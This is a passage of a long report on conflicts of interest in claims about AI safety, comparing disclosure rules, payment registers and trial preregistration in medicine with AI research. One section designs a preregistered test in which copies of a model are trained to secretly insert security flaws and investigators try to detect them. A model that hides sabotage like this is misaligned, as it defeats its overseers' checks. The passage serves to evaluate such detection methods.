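| Someone can punish exaggeration | Partly for a prospectus, because buyers of the shares can sue, but much less for an essay or interview |
| The speaker has a professional duty to the listener | Not in the way a doctor has, since the public is not the executive's client |
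| The listener can soon check the claim | Sometimes for a test result, but not for a forecast about superintelligence |
| The listener hears unbiased advice at the same time | Only if a journalist or committee finds an expert with no stake |

Judged by these conditions, a founder who discloses a stake is more like the coin-jar adviser than the alumni who could choose. But the experiments compared listeners who knew about a conflict with listeners who didn't, and almost everyone already knows that the head of an AI company profits when the company does well. When Amodei wrote that interpretability could give Anthropic "a unique advantage", he told readers little they could not have guessed. A formal disclosure under his essay probably wouldn't warn them much or give him much new licence to exaggerate.

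Disclosure could tell people more when a speaker's stake is less obvious. Casado's statement to the Senate did not mention his firm or its holdings, and a reader of a safety rating may not know that one of the rater's donors owns shares in the top-rated company. Evaluators and their staff can also avoid conflicts more easily than founders can, as METR does by refusing money from AI companies. If they had to publish every payment and shareholding, some would probably turn money down to have less to disclose. Sah and Loewenstein's best evidence is for this effect, which doesn't depend on readers knowing how much to discount a claim.

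Whether an executive would feel licensed is harder to predict. Executives speak to large audiences, and the little remaining evidence for moral licensing comes from people who knew that others were watching. But those audiences also include journalists and rival researchers eager to find mistakes, whom the advisers in the coin-jar experiments did not have to face.

The experiments have other limits. Many of the participants were students, the games lasted a few rounds, and an adviser stood to gain about $10 at most. Larger stakes make exaggeration more tempting but also give a speaker more reputation to lose, and no experiment has tested stakes comparable to a founder's shares in Anthropic. An executive also makes hundreds of statements over many years to people who remember some of them. Over that time, listeners could learn how much to discount the statements, or the executive could learn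 which ones they will believe.

The games also made it unusually easy for listeners to correct for bias, because the advice was a number. An estimator who distrusted a suggestion of $24 could write down $20. Listeners can't adjust the statement that alignment "increasingly looks solvable" in the same way, because it contains no number. Hubinger's statement that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade does contain one. Listeners can lower the figure if they think his job makes him overestimate the danger, or raise it if they think his employer makes him underestimate it.

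## What readers do with a disclosure

The students in the coin-jar experiment had little information besides the advice. Expert readers of a research paper can examine its methods, and journals hope they will read more critically when they know who paid for the work. Trials in medicine have tested whether disclosure has this effect.

### Peer reviewers at a medical journal

*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports the first randomised trial of disclosing conflicts to reviewers during a journal's normal reviewing. Between June 2014 and January 2018, software at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* emailed the authors' full conflict statements to about half of the reviewers. Each manuscript in the main analysis had at least one reviewer who received the statement and one who didn't. The reviewers, who didn't know the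 authors' names, rated from 1 to 5 how desirable the manuscript was for publication.

| Manuscripts | Average score with the statement | Average score without it | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 888 | 2.74 | 2.70 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
| 319 with a declared conflict | 2.96 | 2.85 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| 569 without one | 2.62 | 2.62 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |
| 115 with company funding | 2.88 | 2.85 | 0.03 (−0.24 to 0.30) |

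In an earlier study, the journal's editors said it would typically take a 0.4-point difference to change their decision on a manuscript. In the trial, disclosure statements probably lowered the scores of manuscripts with a declared conflict by no more than 0.05 points. Reviewers also rated seven qualities, such as whether the results supported the conclusions, and the statements didn't noticeably lower any of those scores.

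In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received a disclosure statement remembered it. Reviewers said that conflicts were important and that they could correct for them. But when John and colleagues asked what score they would have given if they had been in the other group, the average changed only from 2.69 to 2.67.

This null result is convincing for conflicts in general but less so for company money. The form covered almost any outside support, so more of the conflicted manuscripts had government funding (140) than company funding (115). Few reviewers would mark down a paper for a government grant. For company funding alone, the trial can't rule out a penalty of about a quarter of a point. Reviewers on average disagreed that the authors had significant conflicts, even for manuscripts with a declared conflict.

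Nobody had told the reviewers what to do with the information either. A reviewer who learns that a drug company paid an author could recommend rejection, check the methods more closely or ask for another expert. John and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on which is right.

### Physicians who did discount

Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues had found the opposite in an experiment they published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012. They gave 269 physicians three abstracts each, describing trials of invented drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina, according to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*. The trials had low, medium or high methodological rigour. Each abstract listed the funder as a large drug company or the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or listed no funder.

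The physicians could tell the rigorous trials from the weak ones, but they trusted industry-funded trials less at every level of rigour. Their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when industry funded the trial as when the NIH did.

Readers can be rational to discount even a rigorous company-funded trial, because the abstract doesn't reveal whether the company withheld data, left other trials unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. The Incidental Economist made this argument but added that nobody knew how large the discount should be. Oostrom later found that most of the sponsor's advantage in psychiatric drug trials came from selective publication, which supports the argument.

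John and colleagues suggest two reasons why experiments like Kesselheim's could overstate how much readers normally respond to a disclosure. People who read several abstracts in a row, each with a different funder, will almost certainly notice the funding. Physicians who know they are in a study also know that they are supposed to distrust industry. Another likely reason is that an abstract gives readers little else to judge by, while a peer reviewer has the whole manuscript.

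Other experiments with abstracts have not clearly shown that readers trust a study less after a disclosure. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with French general practitioners, found no evidence that these statements greatly affected their confidence in the conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation*, Dutch psychiatrists found a trial of an invented antipsychotic about as credible whether or not they knew that industry had funded it, although they were critical of the industry. Psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives or received company funding found the trial more credible than their colleagues did. Readers who have conflicts of interest may therefore be poor at allowing for conflicts in the research they read.

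The best evidence that experts discount work with declared conflicts in ordinary practice comes from citations. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* (Leuz, Malani and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 17,000 articles in seven medical journals. Articles with declared conflicts had over two and a half times as many citations as those without, probably because drug companies seek out leading researchers. To get around this problem, the study looked at researchers who first declared a conflict after many journals tightened their disclosure rules around 2001. It counted citations to an article that each had already published without declaring one. Those citations fell by up to 7% relative to citations to articles by similar researchers who declared nothing.

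The older article had not changed, so readers seem to have changed their minds about its author. The penalty was larger for review articles, where authors have more room for judgment, and for less well-known researchers. If the same holds in AI, disclosure would do the least damage to the credibility of the famous people whose claims reach the most people.

This finding is compatible with the null result among peer reviewers. A reviewer can reasonably judge a manuscript on its contents, but a researcher choosing what to cite also has to decide whom to trust. Readers of claims about AI safety usually have to make the same decision, because the claims often rest on tests that outsiders cannot see.

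### The US register of payments to doctors

Conflict statements depend on authors' honesty. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which Congress passed in 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act, instead requires drug and device companies to report what they give to doctors and teaching hospitals. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, publishes the reports in a searchable database called Open Payments.

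For 2026, companies must report any payment or gift worth at least $13.82, and smaller ones if they total more than $138.13 over the year, according to CMS's *Data Collection*. CMS publishes each year's data by the end of the following June, according to its *Data Overview*, so a payment made in January may not become public for almost 18 months.

The data for 2025 contain 17.07 million records and name 667,898 physicians. PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* divides the $14.67 billion total into $9.50 billion in research payments, $3.92 billion in general payments, such as consulting fees and meals, and $1.25 billion in stakes that doctors or their immediate families held in the companies.

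Few patients seem to use this information. *Public Awareness of and Contact With Physicians Who Receive Industry Payments* (Pham-Kanter et al., 2017) reported a national survey from 2014, the year the database opened. Only 12% of respondents knew that such information was public, and 5% knew whether their own doctor had taken payments. Awareness may have grown since then, but a patient who looks up a doctor still has to judge whether a $2,000 consulting fee makes a prescription less appropriate.

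The effect on trust is also unpredictable. Leuz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sah and others in which disclosing a conflict could make patients trust a source more. Kanter and colleagues found in *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (2019) that people trusted their own doctors less after the national database opened, whether or not those doctors had taken payments. Patients may see a doctor who tells them about a payment in person as honest, and news of a national database may make them suspicious of doctors in general, but neither reaction helps them work out which advice to doubt.

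Researchers and journalists have made better use of payment records. Before Open Payments existed, Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2012), in *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies*, compared authors' conflict statements with company payments that the news organisation ProPublica had compiled. A more recent check of the same kind, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars*, found 116 authors with relevant payments. Of these authors, 77% had declared all of the payments, 10% some and 13% none.

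Economists have also used the records to study whether payments affect prescribing. Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025. What does that mean?* notes that doctors who receive general payments from a company are more likely to prescribe its drug. This may be because companies pay doctors who already like the drug. *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2021) addresses this by following the same doctors over time. Prescriptions of a drug rose just after its maker paid the doctor, with no sign of an earlier rise. The doctors' choices became slightly worse on average, though probably not by enough to harm patients.

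### Doctors who know they are listed

A register can change what doctors do even if no patient reads it. Massachusetts introduced its own disclosure law in 2009, before the national one took effect. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared doctors in the state's border counties with doctors just across the state line. After the law, the Massachusetts doctors wrote fewer prescriptions for statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics, the three types of drug studied. Guo and colleagues think the doctors had begun to monitor themselves.

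This resembles Sah and Loewenstein's finding that advisers often turned down conflicts of interest they would have to disclose. But Lexchin reported that national disclosure did not reduce payments to the doctors who received the most. Total payments also rose by about 11% between 2024 and 2025, although most of the money goes to research and nobody knows what the total would have been without the register.

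### Disclosure in AI research

AI has no equivalent of Open Payments, and its researchers often publish at conferences whose rules are looser than those of medical journals. Since 2020, the paper template for NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has included instructions for authors to declare their funding and any competing financial interests. These declarations go only in the final version, so reviewers don't see them. The 2025 templates for ICML and ICLR, two other leading conferences, included instructions for thanking funders but none for disclosing shares or other outside interests. Organizers of these conferences ask about conflicts of interest when they assign reviewers, but mainly to stop people from reviewing their colleagues' and collaborators' work.

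*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers from the conferences and journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing. At the time, the ACL did not require authors to include a conflict-of-interest statement. Of the papers examined, 27.65% had at least one author affiliated with a company, and the share exceeded a third in 2024. Over the whole period, it averaged 35% at EMNLP, the conference with the most industry involvement, and 18% at workshops.

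Bosten and Kleinberg treated any company affiliation as a conflict. That measure includes people whose employer has no stake in the paper's results, misses academics who own AI shares or depend on a company for grants or computing power, and counts only ties already printed under the authors' names. Bosten and Kleinberg expect a simple statement or checkbox to do much to reduce the harm from such ties. A checkbox could reveal hidden ties, but the *Annals* trial gives little reason to expect reviewers to score papers differently because of it.

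Policy papers can have larger gaps in disclosure. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strong measures. Casper and colleagues found that five of its authors had undeclared company ties. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations", without naming any.

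These ties were hardly secret, since anyone could look up who founded Databricks. But a legislative aide would have had to look up all 17 authors, and could learn from the note only that there was something to find. Casper and colleagues were right to object to the omission, though the 12 other authors also signed the argument for waiting.

GUIDE-LLM, a 2026 checklist for behavioural scientists who use language models, asks for much more thorough disclosure. It covers any relationship with a company that has a financial interest in the technology, including research funding, free computing power or model access, past and present jobs, shares, and relatives who work there. Researchers should declare these ties whether or not they think the ties affected the work.

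Marks and Vollberg (2026) published their completed checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They reported that Marks works for the bank NatWest, that a Swiss public grant had paid about $70 for access to the models, and that no AI company had supported them. Their answer doesn't mention shares, and because the form has a single box for all these ties, a reader can't tell whether the researchers own no shares or overlooked that part of the question. A separate question for each kind of tie would fix this.

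Philosophers are having a similar argument about an open letter, with more than 150 signatories, that asks philosophy journals to make authors declare ties to the AI industry. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, a 2026 essay, supports this but objects to the letter's demand that authors also declare close friendships with company employees. It also argues that philosophers have a career interest in criticising AI, because critical papers are easier to publish, and that declaring a funder does an author little harm if colleagues approve of the funder. A register of funding could not correct for readers' sympathies.

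### What a register of AI interests would need

A rule copied from the Sunshine Act would miss many of the interests that matter in AI. The act doesn't cover companies' own employees, who make many of the claims about AI safety, or shares in publicly traded companies, which have included Anthropic since November 2026.

| | Open Payments | A register for AI |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Doctors and some other clinicians, but not the companies' employees | Anyone who evaluates models, advises or testifies to governments, or publishes safety research, including employees |
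| Shares | Stakes of doctors and their families, except in publicly traded companies | All AI shares and options, including family holdings and shares pledged to charity |
| Support in kind | Meals, travel and other gifts | Free model access and computing power, at market price |
| Indirect payments | Often hard to interpret | The original donor, and that donor's AI holdings |
| Delay | Six to 18 months | A few weeks, and always before testimony |

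Indirect payments need particular care. In *Distribution of industry-sponsored research payments to US physician principal investigators*, Han (2026) found that 78.5% of the $33.9 billion that companies paid for doctors' research between 2016 and 2022 went through other organisations rather than directly to the doctors or teaching hospitals. The rules do not require companies to say how much of a research payment covers expenses and how much is the doctor's pay. Money for AI safety research takes similar routes. A register that named only the last organisation to handle a grant would show that Coefficient Giving had funded an evaluator, but not that the money came from early investors in Anthropic.

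Companies could report salaries, grants and free computing power, as drug companies do. A reporting threshold near $13.82 would mostly add records of inexpensive meals. Companies usually can't tell who holds their shares through a broker, so people would have to declare those themselves, and some would leave them out. Publishing exact holdings would also expose employees to burglary and harassment. Readers would learn almost as much from broad bands, such as $100,000 to $1 million.

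The public would probably read an AI register as rarely as patients read Open Payments. The register's regular users would be journalists, researchers, rival companies and legislative committee staff. They could check declarations like those in the policy article, notice when an evaluator's main donor buys shares in a company the evaluator rates, or learn early about a deal like the one between Epoch AI and OpenAI.

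Evidence from medicine suggests that a register would mainly affect people who can still avoid a conflict, and that readers would respond little to an entry unless someone told them what to do with it. A Senate committee could, for example, require any witness with more than $1 million in AI shares to cite the evidence for each technical claim. Under that rule, Casado would have had to say which "recent advances" had solved the black-box problem.

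Researchers could test such a rule before any legislature adopted it. They could give committee staff a set of real statements about AI, some true and some false, and randomly assign them to see nothing about the speaker's finances, a list of the speaker's holdings, or the list with an instruction to request evidence. They would do best to count how often the staff requested evidence and caught the false statements, rather than rely on the staff's own judgment of whether they had corrected for a conflict, since the reviewers at the *Annals* also believed they could do so.

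## Registering studies before the results are known

A register of interests can show who might be biased, but not which studies a company ran and decided not to publish. Medicine's main remedy for selective publication is registration, in which researchers publicly record a study's methods and main outcome before anyone knows the results.

### What the regulator knew about antidepressants

Outsiders usually can't count unpublished studies. American drug trials are an exception, because a company must register a trial with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it intends to use that trial in seeking approval for a drug. The company states in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It later submits the results, including raw data that the FDA's statisticians analyse for themselves.

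*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used the FDA's reviews to identify 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and then searched the journals for each trial.

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
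| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every published report would have seen 48 successes in 51 trials (94%), whereas the FDA had counted 38 in 74 (51%). In 11 of the trials published as successes, the drug had shown no significant benefit on the planned main outcome. Nine of those papers omitted that result, and two gave it less prominence than a more favorable one.

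The drugs outperformed placebo by an average of 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data, but by 0.41, about a third more, in the journals. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the failed trials or journals had rejected them. In either case, a public register at least lets readers see that a trial took place.

### What journals and the law require

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling patients in or after July 2005.

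*Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) lists the 20 items that researchers had to record, including the funder, the treatment, the number of patients they planned to enrol, the primary outcome and when they would measure it. The timing matters because researchers who measure blood pressure at three, six and 12 months could otherwise report whichever reading looked best. Some drug companies were already entering "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register.

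A 2007 US law requires researchers to register most drug and device trials after phase 1, the first small tests in people. According to COGR, an association of research universities, they must register no later than 21 days after the first participant enrols. They must submit results to ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome, though the law allows some delays. The results of a failed trial can therefore become public even if no journal publishes them.

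### Large heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides striking evidence for registration. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later research teams, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their trials before publication.

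In 12 of the later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If they had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of the later trials might have looked successful.

However, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that researchers used placebos about equally often in both periods, so a switch to tougher comparators doesn't explain the drop. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials.

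Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so most of them probably registered partway through. Registering then could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes, provided they had not yet seen the results. But 8% is low even for big trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Chance, or something particular to these heart trials, probably accounts for part of the drop.

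Antidepressant trials allow a more direct check, because the FDA's files include results that journals left out. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 study with 30 trials of four newer drugs. The FDA again judged half of the trials positive. Journals accurately reported 47% of the trials it did not judge positive, up from 11% for the older drugs (on a slightly revised count). The exaggeration of the drugs' effect in journals had also halved.

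Their list of trials also suggests that registration helped. All 22 trials with a public registry number were published in some form, and none of the six unpublished trials has one. But the unregistered trials may have been older, and by the time of the registered ones, lawsuits over hidden results had given companies another reason to publish.

### Switched outcomes and missing results

Registration can't prevent switched outcomes unless someone compares the register with the paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, and found undeclared discrepancies in 58. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and included 365 new outcomes that were not declared as new.

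Researchers can have good reasons to change an outcome, so Goldacre and colleagues did not count changes that a paper declared. Many of the discrepancies affected only secondary outcomes, but 13 papers omitted at least one primary outcome. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, whose editors had signed the 2005 statement, rejected every letter.

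Registration also does little to control how papers word their conclusions. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* identified 15 antidepressant trials that journals had published as negative, and five of the abstracts still concluded that the treatment worked.

Many results never reach the register. In spring 2026 the FDA estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov, and it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Its commissioner said that sponsors should publish "regardless of the data’s influence on the company’s share price". TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* cites an independent tracker's lower figure of 21.5%. Results that do appear are often late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that studies linked to new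 drugs took longer on average than the one year the law allows.

The FDA can fine violators up to $10,000 in a single proceeding, and up to $10,000 a day if the violation continues (McDermott, *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*). By 2022 it could have collected more than $5 billion in fines, according to the tracker that Turner and colleagues cite. As of April 2026, the agency had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 (FDA Law Blog, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). The table on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page shows no fine against any of the eight recipients. The agency refused a petition to start imposing fines (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*). It sent two more formal notices in October, to Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

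TranspariMED, which campaigns for the release of trial results, partly blames missing results on a badly written law, because officials have to study each trial's files to find out whether the law covers it. It also thinks university researchers mostly fail to report because nobody rewards them for it, so a missing result isn't always a sign that someone had money at stake.

### A registered test of an interpretability method

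To register a test of Amodei's 2027 goal for interpretability, Anthropic would have to put numbers on "reliably" and "most".

Suppose a company says its interpretability method can detect a model that secretly puts security flaws into the code it writes. To test this, its researchers make 40 copies of a model and train 20 of them to insert such flaws. Investigators who don't know which 20 then examine all the copies. Before anyone starts, the company registers the following plan.

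| Item | Entry in the register | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, and how the researchers will train the 40 copies | Switching to a model on which the method works better |
| Main outcome | The number of faulty copies that investigators identify with the method, given one day per copy | Reporting an easier success, such as finding a pattern related to security |
| Threshold | At least 16 of the 20 faulty copies found, and no more than two of the 20 sound copies wrongly flagged | Calling 11 out of 20 "most" |
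| Attempts | One, with settings that the researchers have fixed on other models | Trying many settings and publishing the best |
| Publication | All results within three months, including a failure | Dropping the test if the method fails |

The plan should also include a second group of investigators who can question the copies of the model but not look inside them. If this group finds the fault as often as the first group does, the test is no evidence that finding it required looking inside the model.

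The limit on attempts matters more than it may seem to. Leaving false alarms aside, a method that finds 90% of such faults would reach the threshold about 96% of the time, and a method that finds only 60% would reach it about 5% of the time. But if the company could try the weaker method on ten fresh sets of copies and publish only the best result, its chance of having a success to announce would be:

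$$1 - (1 - 0.051)^{10} \approx 41\%$$

Readers who saw only that success could not know about the other nine attempts. With a registered plan, they would know how many attempts the company had allowed itself, and they could ask why if three months passed without a result. Even an honest pass would be evidence only about planted faults.

### Fast-changing models and secret plans

A drug stays the same during a trial that lasts years, but an AI company may replace a model within weeks. Researchers can therefore register a rule for choosing the model instead of naming a version. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its plan on 25 March 2026 and committed to testing certain kinds of model that four companies had not yet released. The main test used the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, and tests on five later models showed whether the result lasted.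 Outsiders can't tune a study to a model they have never used, but a company's own staff may have used it for months, so the company would have to register its study before giving them access.

Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. Publishing a detailed plan for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might be dangerous, and a company may not want competitors to know what it is about to test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, allows for these concerns. At a minimum, a company must say what results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also say whether it registered its interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

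A company could also publish a cryptographic hash of its plan, a short code that reveals nothing about the plan but no longer matches it if anyone changes a word. But the company could publish hashes of ten plans and reveal only the one that worked, so an outsider would still need to know what each hash was for.

Researchers can't register a discovery they don't expect, such as Anthropic's fourth security incident. The medical editors faced a similar problem and worried about slowing innovation, so they exempted phase 1 trials and let each journal decide about early research into the biology of a disease. AI companies could likewise explore without registering, then register a test before telling legislators that a method works. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of an AI writing system, separates exploration from testing by treating all the cases its researchers had already examined as diagnostic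 data. For the formal test, they fixed the scoring rules, limited how often they could modify the system and kept every failed attempt.

The biggest difference from medicine is that no AI regulator does what the FDA does. A drug company reports its failures to the FDA because it can't sell the drug otherwise, but an AI company can release a model and publish its safety results on its own website. *Reproducibility* (2025) proposes that AI publication venues require registration, which they did not do at the time. Such a rule would cover conference papers but not a chief executive's essay. There is also no archive of unpublished AI safety tests, so nobody can repeat the antidepressant comparison for AI or measure the gap between published and unpublished results.

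### Registered AI studies so far

Some AI researchers have begun to register their studies anyway, with mixed results. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), an experiment on how AI systems generalise, the researchers registered a plan to wait until all 60 runs had finished before evaluating any of them. Their software instead evaluated each run as it ended, so they saw outcomes before they corrected an error and reached a verdict. They disclosed this lapse, which would not have counted as one without a registered plan.

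*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) reports 147 amendments to its plan. Readers might reasonably wonder how much a plan with that many changes constrained the study, though the researchers logged each change and kept every negative result. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI models, says that its researchers registered their plan before posting the paper. That is a weak assurance, because they could still have seen the data before registering.

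None of these studies tests an AI company's claim to have made a model safe. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting AI evaluations, could be a step toward registering tests of such claims. It covers whether developers publicly registered an evaluation's design before building it, including how they would select or exclude tasks.

### What AI companies already commit to

The large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will apply if a model reaches them. A framework resembles a registered threshold because the company writes it before testing the model. But the company can usually choose the tests, judge whether a result crosses the threshold, and rewrite the framework later. METR and Anthropic could therefore interpret similar evidence about the July models differently. Anthropic dropped its pause commitments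 openly, much as a researcher might declare a changed outcome, but anyone relying on those commitments still lost them.

Companies also publish system cards, which report test results for a new model around the time of its release. These can be long and frank, but readers usually can't tell which tests the company planned, how often it ran them or which it left out. Brockman's claim that Astra was OpenAI's "most aligned model yet" has the same weakness, because OpenAI could have chosen the measures after seeing the scores. Before training its next model, the company could register the tests it will use to decide whether it can make that claim again.

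## Disinterested reviewers and pooled funding

A company that registers its tests in advance still runs them and interprets the results. Medicine and environmental regulation have tried two ways of having someone else judge the results. One allows only reviewers who have no financial stake. The other pays reviewers with the industry's money, but no company can choose its own reviewers or make their pay depend on what they conclude.

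### The ban on conflicted editorialists

In 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine*, then edited by Arnold Relman, stopped accepting editorials and review articles from anyone with a financial interest in a company whose product the article discussed, or in a competitor. Researchers submitting original studies only had to disclose their ties. Readers can examine the methods and numbers in a trial report, but they have to trust the judgment of someone writing an editorial.

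In 2000 the journal's editors admitted that 19 of the 40 drug reviews they had published since 1997 broke its own rule. Two years later a new editor, Jeffrey Drazen, narrowed the ban to "significant" interests, so that an author could accept up to $10,000 a year from a company. He and a colleague explained that in two years they had managed to publish only one review of a novel drug treatment.

The argument resumed in 2015, when Drazen published three articles by Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist who wrote for the journal. She argued that suspicion of industry had gone further than the evidence of harm justified and could discourage useful collaboration. Robert Steinbrook, Jerome Kassirer and Marcia Angell, all former editors at the journal, replied in the *BMJ* that society expects judges to step aside from cases in which they have a financial stake. The *BMJ* had announced a year earlier that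 it would phase out educational articles by authors with industry ties.

Some of the best evidence for the ban had appeared in the journal itself. In 1998 Henry Stelfox and colleagues surveyed authors who had written about the safety of a class of heart drugs. Of those who supported the drugs, 96% had financial ties to a manufacturer, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critics. Companies may have hired people who already liked the drugs, but that hardly matters to an editor choosing a reviewer, because a reviewer with ties to the manufacturer will probably favour the drug either way.

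### How conflicted FDA advisers vote

The FDA asks panels of outside experts to vote on whether drugs are safe and effective. US law bars experts with a financial interest in the decision unless the agency finds that its need for their expertise outweighs the conflict and grants a waiver. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to grant fewer waivers each year, then dropped that limit in 2012.

Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 panel meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one participant disclosed a conflict in 73% of them. Excluding members with conflicts would have made many votes somewhat less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed any outcome the researchers could check.

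Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) had far more data, on nearly 1,400 members from 1997 to 2011, and could separate different kinds of tie. Members with a financial interest only in the drug's sponsor had about 1.5 times the usual odds of voting in the sponsor's favor. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had about five times the usual odds. A member otherwise equally likely to vote either way would back the sponsor 60% of the time with the financial interest and 83% of the time with the advisory board seat. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no such bias.

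A ban on every financial tie would exclude many reviewers who vote much like those without ties. AI company employees are a greater concern, since most of their wealth may be in one company's shares. A consultant who has worked for four rival labs might be a safer choice than an employee with shares in one, although the consultant could still favour the industry as a whole.

### Can a panel do without the best-informed people?

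The main objection to bans is that companies hire the people who know most. A 2007 study for the FDA found that members with more expertise were more likely to have needed waivers, which gives the objection some support. Drazen's trouble finding reviewers does too.

A review panel can learn from experts who have financial conflicts without letting them vote. The World Health Organization's cancer agency invites specialists with conflicts to its meetings on what causes cancer. They can answer questions and join discussions, but cannot draft the assessment of the evidence or vote on the conclusion. An AI company's engineers could likewise explain their logs to a review panel and then leave the room. Some experts can also remove the conflict, as Beth Barnes of METR did by selling her OpenAI shares.

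This works less well when the panel can't tell whether the specialist has left something out. Cancer researchers can look up most of the relevant studies, but someone reviewing an unreleased AI model may depend on its developers to find out which logs exist.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, a Boston nonprofit founded in 1980, has traditionally received about half its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from motor vehicle manufacturers. Each side had reason to distrust research that the other paid for alone. The institute's directors are independent of both. One committee of scientists selects the studies, and another that had no part in the selection reviews the results. The institute publishes the results whether or not they suit its funders.

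Its most important test concerned the Six Cities study, which Harvard researchers published in 1993. They had followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years and, after adjusting for smoking and other risks, found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this study when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality.

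Harvard instead asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and the team had access to the original records. In 2000 the team reported that the data were sound apart from minor errors and that the main result held up under many other methods of analysis. It also reported findings the original researchers had not emphasised, including a stronger link between pollution and death among people with less education.

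Carmakers had therefore helped pay for work that supported tighter pollution rules. One case doesn't prove that pooled funding prevents bias, because any competent reanalysis would probably have confirmed a good study. But critics could no longer object that only Harvard had seen the data.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Much stronger evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system on 473 plants.

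The old system had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers changed four things:

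- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Other plants reported paying 24,000 on average.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
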